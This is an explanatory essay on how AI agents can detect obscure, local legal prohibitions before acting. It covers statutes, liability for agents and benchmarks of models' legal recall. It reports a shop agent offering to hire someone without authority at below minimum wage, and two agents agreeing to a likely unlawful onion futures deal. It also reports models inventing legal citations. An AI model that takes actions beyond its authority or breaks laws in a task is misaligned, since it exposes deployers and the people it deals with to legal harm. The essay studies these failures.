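# How autonomous agents can recognize obscure, jurisdiction-specific legal prohibitions before acting

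## What it means for an agent to recognize a prohibition

Legal recognition is an AI agent's ability to find out, before it acts, that a law forbids what it plans to do. An agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that pursues a task by using tools such as email, search, ordering or payment. Businesses already use agents to source goods, answer customers and negotiate terms. The deployer, the person or organization that puts an agent to work and gives it instructions, can hardly list every law that might affect the task. Some of those laws are obscure prohibitions. They are in force and forbid acts most people would think ordinary, but people rarely cite, enforce or discuss them. Many apply in only one country, state or city.

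### The onion contract

A clear example comes from a small office shop for staff at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, set up an agent nicknamed Claudius to run the shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers the second phase of the experiment, in which Claudius had a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, who acted as chief executive. Both agents ran on the same underlying model.

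A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Neither agent raised a concern, and Cash wrote up the terms enthusiastically. Bulk suppliers were charging roughly $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so Cash used a middle estimate of $0.65 for 400 lb, a baseline of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, so the shop would never handle them, and the parties would "exchange difference". The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was above the baseline, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was below. At either $0.80 or $0.50 a pound, the payment would be $60.

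Then another staff member told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US federal law. Cash canceled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach".

The shop had several safeguards that might have helped. Claudius had web search and a browser, but the messages Anthropic published show research only into suppliers, not the law. Cash, the chief executive, had required its own approval for every financial decision. It reviewed the onion deal, but it ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of Claudius's blind spots for that reason. Anthropic had also withheld any payment interface so that a human would check each purchase, but the onion deal required only the shop's agreement, not a purchase.

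A second incident involved a much better-known law. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. The deployer could have given Claudius the authority to hire, but no instruction from Anthropic could have made the wage lawful.

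These are anecdotes about 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) from a workplace where some staff enjoyed trying to trip up the shopkeeper. They show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often.

### From text to action

A language model by itself only produces text. Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, describes the move from producing content to taking actions with limited human involvement. Tool calls make that move possible. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads the result and chooses what to do next. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, describes a system that forms subgoals, picks tools, evaluates the results and repeats this cycle over many steps. In the first phase of the shop, Anthropic gave Claudius tools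 for searching the web, emailing wholesalers, keeping notes and changing checkout prices, along with a Slack channel for talking to customers.

Tool calls matter for the law because software can hold a request to pay or to order until a legal check has finished. A legal check is any step in which the agent, or software around it, tests a planned act against the law before carrying it out. In the onion episode, a check on the payment tool alone would have come too late, because people can make contracts with words alone and Cash had set out the terms in a chat message.

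### The parts of a law

Legislatures pass statutes. Government agencies write regulations, which are usually more detailed, under powers that statutes give them. A provision is a single rule in either, such as a section or an article. A jurisdiction is a territory or authority with its own law, such as a country, a US state, a city or the European Union. Jurisdictions overlap, so a shop in San Francisco is subject to federal, state and city law at once. Their laws also differ. For example, California sets its own minimum wage, so an hourly rate that is illegal there may be legal in a neighboring state.

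The onion ban takes up a few lines in the agriculture title (title 7) of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes. It forbids selling onions for future delivery through contracts made on a United States board of trade (roughly, an exchange) or subject to such a board's rules. Violating it is a misdemeanor with a fine of up to $5,000. In 2010 Congress added motion picture box office receipts to the sentence that prohibits these onion contracts.

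Lawyers read such a sentence as a set of elements, all of which an act must meet before the provision applies. Here the elements are a contract of sale, onions or box office receipts as the goods, future delivery, and the stated connection with a US board of trade. The terms have the meanings given in the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal statute on commodity trading, so nobody can apply the ban from its own text alone. Anthropic's post treats the engineer's proposal as exactly what Congress outlawed, but nothing in the post suggests that anyone checked whether a private deal over office chat meets every element.

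### Wrong in itself, or wrong because a law forbids it

Nothing about the onion deal looks wrong. Both sides could see the terms, the sums were small, and the engineer wanted a predictable price. Lawyers distinguish acts that are *mala in se*, or wrong in themselves, from acts that are *mala prohibita*, or wrong only because a law forbids them. This distinction helps explain why the agents had so few clues that the deal might be illegal. Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, an eighteenth-century survey of English law, gives murder, theft and perjury as examples of the first kind. Its examples of matters indifferent in themselves, which a legislature may forbid or leave alone, include exporting wool and possessing a partridge in August.

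In *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, Lee and Sarch offer a more exact test. Conduct is *malum prohibitum* if it is not morally wrong independently of the law, and if the law is a substantial and unavoidable part of the explanation for why it is supposed to be wrong. Their example is a US rule that requires people in trade to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the tax authorities. They argue that without this rule, hardly anyone would think it immoral not to report a large cash payment. Conduct can still be wrong in itself even if it was impossible before a law existed. Nobody could lie on a tax form before the government created the form, but doing so is wrong in itself because lying to the government was already wrong.

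For an agent, the practical difference is which cues are available. A model that has learned from a vast body of human writing and been trained to refuse harmful requests has something that functions like a moral sense, so it can recognize a fraud or a threat without looking anything up. In the shop's first phase, Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and attempts to get instructions for making harmful substances. In the second phase, newer models agreed to the onion deal. One would expect this pattern if models refuse in response to signs of harm and the onion deal showed none, although this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which would make them especially likely to grant a favor that seemed harmless.

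Moral sense can help a little. Lee and Sarch point out that the cash-reporting rule may serve as a proxy for catching money laundering that is otherwise hard to detect. An agent alert to laundering might therefore suspect that some rule about large cash payments exists, but it could not work out the $10,000 figure or the form the trader has to file.

Philosophers still dispute where the line between *mala in se* and *mala prohibita* falls. In *The Malum prohibitum—Malum in se Distinction and the Wrongfulness Constraint on Criminalization* (2016), Dimock draws it differently, defining *mala in se* as acts that any just political community must prohibit and *mala prohibita* as acts that it may prohibit but need not. If a just society may either permit or prohibit an act, different societies will probably choose differently, so anyone who trades across borders has only weak evidence that such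 an act is lawful in one place because it is lawful in another.

### Why ignorance seldom excuses

A deployer gains little by pleading that neither it nor its agent had heard of the law. Blackstone argued that people have to learn a rule once the state has published it, because if ignorance were an excuse, the law could "always be eluded with impunity". But he made this duty conditional on lawmakers publishing rules as openly and clearly as possible, unlike the emperor Caligula, who reportedly had his laws written in tiny letters and hung on high pillars.

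American courts keep the rule that ignorance of the law is no defense, with narrow exceptions. In a 1971 case about a shipment of sulfuric acid, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to regulations as well as statutes. The main exception relevant to commerce is for crimes whose definition includes knowledge of the law. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Court said Congress had softened the rule for certain tax crimes because tax law is complex. In such cases, prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke a legal duty he knew he had.

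The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lambert v. California* (1957) also sets a constitutional limit. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. The Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not registered, since she had done nothing except be present and there were no "circumstances which might move one to inquire" about a duty to register. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, predicted that the decision would remain an isolated one. The decision would do little to protect a shop anyway, because drafting a price contract is an act, and a fixed price for a commodity months ahead is arguably a circumstance that should move someone to inquire.

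The onion ban contains no word such as "willfully". Courts sometimes read a mental element into a statute that lacks one, as Frankfurter noted, so the omission does not settle what a prosecutor would have to prove. But the chance that a court would do so here is a weak basis for a defense.

### Who answers for the agent

An AI system cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so a person or an organization must be responsible for what it does. The law settled this long ago for human agents. *Jurisdiction of Commission; liability of principal for act of agent*, a section of the Commodity Exchange Act, states the rule at 7 U.S.C. 2(a)(1)(B). If an official, agent or other person is acting for someone else (the principal) within the scope of their employment or office, any act, omission or failure counts as the principal's as well as their own. The principal can be an individual, a partnership, a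 corporation or a trust.

This rule may not apply directly to Claudius, for two reasons. Congress wrote it for agents in the older, legal sense, who are persons. The onion ban also uses the Commodity Exchange Act's vocabulary but is not part of that Act, according to a note in the Code. The rule still illustrates how the law assigns responsibility, and a court might reach the same result in an onion case on other legal grounds.

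In *Agentic AI Part II* (June 2026), the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit wrote that responsibility for an agent's actions is unsettled in the United States. The firm expects courts to ask whether the deployer authorized the conduct, either through instructions and settings or by leading outsiders to believe that the agent had authority. A deployer that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized act may also be held responsible for it. Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against the maker of an applicant-screening tool on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

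Deployers cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the AI. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline liable for what the chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. In California, AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, says the law bars civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, they keep their other defenses, including evidence that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Britain's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible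 for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

### The five steps of recognition

The colleague who stopped the onion deal seems to have recognized the prohibition in one step, by remembering an odd law. An agent that cannot rely on remembering such a law has to recognize the prohibition in several steps.

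1. Notice: see that the planned act raises a legal question at all. In the shop, the cue was a price fixed now for a commodity in January.
2. Jurisdiction: work out whose law applies. Anthropic's shops were in San Francisco, New York and London, so the answer could change with the customer.
3. Find: locate the provision, in this case a few lines in the agriculture title of the U.S. Code.
4. Apply: compare the act with each element, using the legal definitions of the terms.
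5. Decide: go ahead, change the plan, ask a human or refuse.

In practice, these steps do not always happen in order. An agent may have to read a provision to learn whether it applies to a foreign buyer, and a search begun for one reason may reveal an unsuspected problem. An agent that searches and finds nothing leaves a record that someone can review, but a failure at the first step leaves none. Claudius and Cash apparently never asked whether a law might apply, so their ability to search for, read and reason about the Act made no difference.

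Cash's prompt retreat is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. It shows that the agent would drop a plan when a person said it was illegal, but not that the agent had found the provision or compared it with the contract. In the same shop, Claudius once accepted, without evidence, a staff member's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. An agent that yields to any confident statement about the law will also give up lawful deals when someone wrongly says they are illegal.

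Not knowing a law is also a different fault from knowing it and breaking it, and *Cheek* shows that courts can draw this distinction finely. The pilot's belief that wages were not income could defeat the charge, however unreasonable it was, if the jury accepted that he sincerely held it. His belief that the tax laws were unconstitutional could not, because it showed that he knew what they required. An agent can be in a condition between ignorance and knowing violation. A model may have been trained on text about the Onion Futures Act, and be able to describe it on request, without connecting it to a colleague who wants cheap onions in January. An agent that lacks the law needs a source to consult, while one that fails to make the connection needs something that prompts it to ask whether a law applies. Law-following AI, the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that *The Law-Following AI Framework*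 (2025) examines, would have agents reject illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for, but an agent can do that only if it has already recognized the prohibition.

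## Why some prohibitions are hard to find

Anyone can read the onion ban online for free, but an agent researching office purchases or fixed-price contracts could still miss it, because it is listed among the penalties for commodity traders in the agriculture title of the U.S. Code. Other obscure prohibitions are hard to find for other reasons, so a search that finds one may miss another.

### Statutes that have fallen out of use

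Legislatures seldom repeal a law merely because prosecutors have stopped using it. The House Judiciary Committee's *Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2025), a report on a bill that would require the government to list federal crimes, gives the example of 18 U.S.C. 336. According to the committee, this 1948 law makes it illegal to write a check for less than one dollar. The committee mentions no prosecutions under it and presents it as a law Congress should have reviewed.

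The statute is narrower than the committee's summary. It covers notes, checks, tokens and similar obligations for less than $1 only if they are meant to circulate as money or to take the place of lawful money. A shop agent can therefore send a customer a 60-cent refund check, but it should be more careful about issuing 50-cent tokens that staff can spend in other shops. The Code prints this section in the same form as laws that prosecutors use every week, so an agent can't tell from the text which laws are dormant.

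### Bans on a single product

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a set date at a price fixed now. Farmers use futures to protect themselves against low prices at harvest, and US exchanges offer them for corn, milk, hogs and many other goods. Someone who knew only this would expect exchanges to offer onion futures too.

Onions are an exception because of a market manipulation in 1955. McComb's *A Volatile Vegetable* describes how the onion farmer Vincent Kosuga and the produce distributor Sam Siegel cornered the Chicago onion market, gaining enough control of the supply to push up the price. Kosuga used futures contracts to lock in the record-high prices, then flooded the market with onions. His contracts gained value as the price fell, because he could buy onions at the new price and deliver them at the old one. At the lowest point, a fifty-pound bag of onions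 sold for no more than the empty bag was worth. The crash hurt farmers as well as speculators, and Michigan growers lobbied for a ban on onion futures trading. The ban became law on August 28, 1958, and took effect thirty days later.

Congress added film box office receipts to the ban in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, a very long financial reform law. The main text of the section does not give the date the addition took effect. A note in the U.S. Code gives it as 360 days after July 21, 2010, or later where the change required new regulations. An agent that read only the main text could not tell whether a box office contract made in early 2011 was lawful.

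An agent that used economic reasoning to guess which farm contracts a sensible legislature would forbid would also have little reason to pick onions. McComb, who wants Congress to repeal the onion futures ban, cites a 1963 study by the Stanford economist Roger Gray, who found that onion prices were most stable during the years when futures trading was legal. With the ban in place, prices rose about 400% between October 2006 and April 2007, then fell 96% by the following March. These swings do not prove that the ban made prices unstable, since onions rot and the US crop is small.

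### Limits inside definitions

Sometimes an agent finds the right law and still gets the wrong answer because a definition elsewhere determines whom the law covers. For example, 31 U.S.C. 5336 requires reporting companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, who owns them, and makes it unlawful to willfully fail to do so. The statute defines reporting companies to include both companies formed in the United States and foreign companies registered to do business there.

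In 2025 FinCEN narrowed a definition in its regulation 31 CFR 1010.380. *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* (McLaughlin, 2026) classes the change as neither clearly deregulatory nor clearly regulatory. The change exempts domestic companies and US persons, but foreign companies still have to file and face new deadlines.

An agent that set up a Delaware company and read only the statute would prepare a report that FinCEN no longer requires. An agent that had read only news of the exemption might make a more dangerous mistake, registering a British company to do business in Delaware and missing a reporting duty that still applies.

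### Local licenses and permits

Many ordinary acts are unlawful without a permit. Section 20-453 of New York City's Administrative Code makes it unlawful to act as a general vendor, someone who sells goods or services in a public space, without a license. People who sell only newspapers, books and similar printed matter do not need one. An agent that hired someone to sell company T-shirts from a sidewalk table would therefore have to arrange a license, even if there were nothing objectionable about the shirts, the price or the buyers. A search for laws against selling T-shirts would probably miss this requirement.

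Local permit requirements are common. *Business Regulation and Business Starts in California* (Neumark, Bohn and Wohl, 2025) uses a state database of permits for people opening a business. In the median California locality, a business needs about eight local permits, averaged across industries. Half of localities require between seven and nine. The permits include certificates of occupancy, sidewalk vending permits, hazardous materials licenses and industrial wastewater permits. San Francisco is slightly below the median, while Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose are well above it.

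An agent that takes over an existing shop may assume, often correctly, that the owner already has the necessary permits. That assumption becomes risky when the agent adds a new kind of product or opens in another city.

### Regulations with penalties in another statute

Congress often uses a separate statute to make it a crime to break an agency's regulations, so a reader of the regulation may not realize that it carries a criminal penalty. The House Judiciary Committee mentions a national park regulation, 36 CFR 2.15, which forbids visitors to let a pet make noise that frightens wildlife. The penalty of up to six months in prison is in the federal criminal code, at 18 U.S.C. 1865.

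Commodity trading has a longer chain of this kind. Under 7 U.S.C. 13a, the section after the onion ban, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission can order an exchange or its staff to stop violating the Commission's regulations. Anyone covered by the order who disobeys it after the time for appeal has passed commits a misdemeanor. The penalty is a fine of up to $500,000, six months to a year in prison, or both, and each day of disobedience is a separate offense. An agent would have to connect the regulation, the order and the statute to learn this.

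Part of a rule may also be missing from the public text. Agencies sometimes require businesses to follow technical standards that private organizations write and sell. The House committee cites research by McLaughlin, who cataloged more than 5,000 sets of these standards and found 2,269 behind paywalls. An agent without a subscription could find the regulation and still not know what it requires.

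### How much law there is

*Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic count of crimes in federal statutes. It found that 1,510 of the 48,367 sections in the U.S. Code created at least one crime as of 2019, up from 1,111 in 1994. It estimated that those 1,510 sections contained 5,199 crimes.

The researchers found that obvious keywords were a poor guide to which sections create crimes. They checked 100 sections containing a form of "fine" by hand, and only 28 created a crime. Some of the others were about civil fines, and one was about fine art. In a sample of 100 sections for "violate", only seven created a crime. They eventually settled on twelve longer phrases, and 98 of 100 sampled sections with at least one of these phrases created a crime. The method would catch the onion ban, which provides that an offender shall "be fined not more than $5,000".

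They also checked two samples of 100 sections that contained none of their phrases, and found no crimes. This is reassuring, but the search could still have missed many. If 1.5% of the remaining sections (about 700) created crimes, a sample of 200 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The total of 5,199 crimes is even less certain. To estimate it, the researchers counted the crimes in a sample of sections, found an average of about three per section in the main criminal title and four elsewhere, and multiplied.

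Regulations are far longer. The RegData project counts five expressions that usually signal a binding rule: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". Using its figures, the White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) reports about 400,000 such restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations in 1970 and 1.1 million in 2024. The Code contains more than 100 million words. After a year of deregulation under President Trump, McLaughlin found only 9,751 fewer restrictions, a fall of 0.87%.

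Restriction counts measure how much text an agent might have to search, not how many acts the law forbids. The onion ban contains "shall" four times, so the method would count it as four restrictions, and it would miss a ban that uses none of the five expressions. The counts also leave out guidance documents, which technically bind no one but which, as the White House notes, businesses generally obey because ignoring them can bring enforcement.

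States add their own regulations. Neumark and colleagues counted 420,434 restrictions in California. They estimate that the average business there is subject to 3,737, compared with 1,400 in the median state. At the low end, the Pacific Research Institute's *The Most-Regulated State In The Union* counts around 31,000 restrictions in Idaho. ProMarket cautions against ranking states this way, because larger states tend to make more rules and the counts correlate with population at 0.76. The volume still matters for an agent that sells nationwide, because it has to find the relevant rule in each state's text.

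Many of the organizations that publish these counts want fewer laws. That is a good reason to examine their claims about the cost of regulation, but it matters less for word counts that anyone can repeat.

### Why nobody has an exact count

Neither Congress nor the Justice Department knows how many federal crimes exist, according to the House committee. One reason is that federal law has no general definition of a crime, as a Federalist Society paper points out. Another is that Congress has scattered crimes throughout the U.S. Code instead of keeping them all in the title called "Crimes and Criminal Procedure". Congress also uses no standard wording to create crimes, and some sections that impose only civil penalties are worded almost the same way as criminal ones.

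Even someone who found every relevant section would have to decide how many crimes each one contains, and the total would depend on that decision. In the 1980s, Justice Department staff went through the Code's 23,000 pages by hand and counted about 3,000 crimes. If a statute listed several traditional crimes, such as theft and burglary, they counted each separately, but if it listed several newer offenses, they counted them all as one.

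Estimates for regulations are much rougher, partly because separate statutes set the penalties. *Federal Criminal Code Reform*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, says that the government can enforce at least 10,000 federal regulations criminally, and possibly as many as 300,000.

The lack of a complete index of prohibitions matters more for an agent than their exact number, because software cannot check a planned act against every one. If a search finds nothing, the act may be legal, or the search may have used the wrong words.

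### The government's attempt to list its regulatory crimes

The United States has begun to build part of such an index. President Trump signed Executive Order 14294 on May 9, 2025, giving agencies a year to publish a list of every regulation they enforce that carries a criminal penalty (Federal Register, 2025). Each entry must include the range of penalties and the *mens rea*, the state of mind that prosecutors must prove. Agencies must update their lists at least once a year.

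The order describes the Code of Federal Regulations as having over 48,000 sections. Canaparo and colleagues give nearly the same figure for the U.S. Code, a different body of law, so the drafters may have confused the two.

Several lists appeared shortly before the deadline. The Department of Justice (2026) published 62 offenses on April 28 and gave other agencies a model spreadsheet, which should make the lists easier for software to combine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency published their lists on May 8 (Orrick InfoBytes, *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses*, 2026). The Bureau's list contained dozens of offenses. The Environmental Protection Agency published its list the same day, arranged by environmental statute (Liskow & Lewis, *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses*).

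An agent can search these official lists, but they have gaps where obscure prohibitions are most likely to be. The Justice Department told its staff to prioritize offenses that it had enforced, had threatened to enforce or intended to enforce. A forgotten regulation meets none of those conditions. The order also covers only regulations, so no agency has to list the onion ban, which is a statute. It does not cover state or city laws either.

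A regulation missing from the lists is still law. The order strongly discourages criminal enforcement of unlisted offenses, but it gives defendants no right they could rely on in court, and a later president could revoke it. It also exempts the enforcement of laws related to immigration, national security and defense, which could matter to an agent that ships sensitive goods abroad.

The bill behind the House committee's report, the Count the Crimes to Cut Act, would fill the largest federal gap. It would require the Attorney General to list every federal statutory crime with its elements, penalty, *mens rea* and number of prosecutions in each of the previous 15 years. A free public index would follow. An agent could then see what the onion ban requires and whether prosecutors use it. The House passed the bill in December 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a similar version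 in April 2026. In *H.R. 2159, Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Justice Department would need 35 attorneys for the work, at a cost of $7 million through 2031.

### Why rarity matters twice

A rarely used law is hard to learn about because few people write about it. Most people describe a planned act in everyday words rather than the words of a statute. Language models learn largely from text, and news stories, legal advice and court decisions connect the everyday words to the statutory ones. If a provision appears in an official code and almost nowhere else, a model has few chances to learn that connection.

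The onion ban is unusually well known for an obscure law. McComb mentions a *Planet Money* podcast episode, a *Fortune* article and a repeal campaign at the University of Chicago. The two agents in Anthropic's shop still overlooked it, which suggests that agents may also miss laws that have attracted no such attention.

Errors about a law also last longer when few people discuss it. An agent that relied on the House committee's one-line summary of 18 U.S.C. 336 would refuse to write a lawful refund check. Other sources would probably contradict a mistake like this about a familiar law, but here the agent might have to read the statute itself to discover it.

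Second, a rarely enforced law is hard to interpret. Courts settle the meaning of disputed words when they decide cases, so a law without cases may leave basic questions open, such as whether the onion ban covers a private deal over office chat. Enforcement also generates much of the writing about a law, including press releases and law firms' warnings to clients, so a law that nobody enforces is likely to lack publicity too.

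Prosecution statistics only partly show which rules are still enforced. In *Government Regulatory Prosecutions for March 2026*, TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, places 84% of that month's cases under "Other-Regulatory Offenses", a category that does not identify the rules involved. The Department of the Interior, which runs the national parks, referred 79% of the cases, so an agent should not assume that a rule about noisy pets is no longer enforced just because it sounds trivial.

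## What language models know about statutes without looking them up

An agent that does not search for a law has only what its language model learned in training. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to better predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The model becomes likely to connect onions with futures and a ban if many documents do, but it may not if only a few do, since it does not store the Onion Futures Act as an entry it can look up later. Researchers measure this kind of memory with closed-book tests, in which the model answers questions without documents or a search tool.

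### Why models miss rare facts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

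Two further checks tested whether rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without the documents that matched selected questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matches before the deletion, which suggests that the model had relied on those documents to answer correctly.

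When a subject and its answer rarely appeared together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. A model could therefore be trained on many documents about onions and many about futures without learning that US law bans trading in onion futures.

Collecting more web pages may not fix this. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that they mostly overlapped in which facts they covered well and which they covered poorly.

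### Whether larger models close the gap

Larger models remember more, but in 2022 accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly with size. From that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on them, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM had.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a later study of how well 38 models remember scholarly references, also finds that size helps. Accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and how often the training data covers the topic. Below a certain point on the curve, models mostly make up references that follow a standard template. Larger models get past that point on less frequently cited material, but they do not improve equally on every topic.

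The largest models may already store many rare facts that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes storing a fact from recalling it when asked. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the tested facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed pages. Among the facts it had stored, the gap in recall between popular and rarely viewed pages was far larger. If laws behave like Wikipedia facts, a bigger model will store more obscure prohibitions but will not necessarily recall them when they apply.

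Further training on legal text can teach a model the style of legal answers without teaching it much of the law. *GRACE* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about Canadian law using the text of the relevant act. Without the act, the model still wrote fluent legal answers, but the share of its citations that could not be matched to the source text rose from 19.5% to 83.2%.

### What current models remember

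The most recent large test, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), is from Thailand. It covers 33 models and 500 questions drawn from court decisions. In the closed-book part, each model received the facts, the question and the date of the case. Three AI judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest from memory, at 7.40, only slightly below the 8.04 it scored when the researchers supplied the sections the court had relied on. The best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, scored only 3.92 from memory. A deployer that runs a shop agent on a cheap model should therefore not assume that the model will recall the law as well as the leading models do.

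All 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory existed, while 53% of those cited by one small Nvidia model did not. Citing the right sections was harder. No model scored above 0.60 from memory on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both missing sections the court cited and citing others. Some of the extra sections were probably relevant, because models tended to cite more law than the court had.

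These results show that the best models can recall a lot of the Thai law that people litigate. The test used only cases in which a court had applied at least three substantive provisions, so it could not include a dormant ban that no court ever mentions.

Models do much worse on specific rules without multiple-choice options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, none from the newest generation, on 1,042 questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. Written answers were scored by how closely they matched an expert's, and no model scored above 0.45 out of 1. A separate check found that only about half of the laws the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong law or did not exist.

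The contrast was even sharper for regulations. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), models answered 16% to 36% of questions about Mexican regulations correctly from memory and 97% to 100% when they had the relevant text. No model got a question right from memory and then wrong with the text. Evidently, the questions were easy and the models missed them because they didn't know the rules.

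A model can score high on a law exam and still have this weakness. A model described in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) answered 92.7% of 300 exam questions correctly from memory, and giving it the correct statutory article raised that only to 94.3%. Each question had three options, so the model could often reach the answer by ruling out the other two, which an agent planning a purchase can't do because it has no list of possible answers.

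### How accuracy varies by place

Models also know some places' laws better than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts and removed anything that revealed where they had happened. They then presented each problem to three leading models of late 2024 as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked them to name a law and summarize it for each city. Lawyers checked the summaries against the laws themselves.

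Errors appeared in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some were small, such as a reference to the wrong subsection, but major errors appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of answers respectively. The models almost never invented a whole law. When they made a mistake, they usually named a real law but got the section or its contents wrong.

The results for Sydney suggest that models are weakest on local law. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited Australia's federal employment statute and in all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales statute on renting a home.

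Curran and colleagues suggest that bigger jurisdictions generate more online text about their laws, and note that California has about five times as many people as New South Wales. Population cannot be the whole explanation, because England and Wales have more people than California. How a jurisdiction organizes its law may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, most often California's large codes, but 78 for London.

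These error rates may understate the risk for an agent. The researchers counted every answer that no written law applied as free of error, but a wrong answer of this kind would let an agent break an obscure prohibition. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave this answer in a quarter of cases, and excluding those cases raises its overall error rate from 53% to 71%. When all the models are combined, the exclusion doesn't change the order of the three cities.

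Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, found similar differences within the United States. They built LaborBench, a set of questions about state unemployment insurance law, from tables that government lawyers spend about six months a year compiling. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state defines "employer" differently from federal law, three models averaged 54% without any documents, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

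The average combines models that erred in opposite directions. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely answered yes and recognized only 11% of the provisions that existed, so an agent built on it would miss most rules. GPT-4o mini recognized 76%, but it answered yes so often that most of its yes answers were wrong, and an agent relying on it would frequently raise false alarms.

Supplying the state's law improved models' scores more for smaller states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for Idaho rose by 0.30 and the score for California by only 0.05. The correlation between state population and improvement was -0.40. This fits the explanation that models had been trained on less text about small states, but it does not prove it.

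LaborBench scores need some caution because the answer key is incomplete. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) found that many of a legal research tool's apparent mistakes were real provisions that the government lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised the tool's accuracy from 83% to 92%. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may also have been correct.

### What has changed since 2024

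Many warnings about legal AI still rest on *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked models about US federal court cases. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), they found hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in 58% of GPT-4's answers and 88% of Llama 2's. Those models are now several generations old, and the figures cover cases, not statutes.

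The best models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal reasoning (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). By late 2026, the strongest models in the Thai test had almost stopped inventing sections.

The rate of invented citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, according to research cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. A model that reasons more can also cite more. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned 681 laws and precedents when it had no examples to follow, and 35% were false. GPT-4o mentioned 103, of which 12% were false.

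A deployer therefore needs results for the specific model its agent uses, preferably on the law where it will operate. An alarming figure from 2024 is not a good substitute, nor is a perfect score from the best model of 2026.

### Three ways to get a law wrong

A model can get a law wrong for at least three reasons. It may never have learned the rule, it may have applied another jurisdiction's rule, or it may have learned a rule that has since changed.

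A model that never learned a rule has to guess or admit that it does not know. Models seem not to have learned the rules in the Mexican results, since accuracy was low from memory and almost perfect with the text. The same is probably true of many obscure prohibitions, because so little is written about them.

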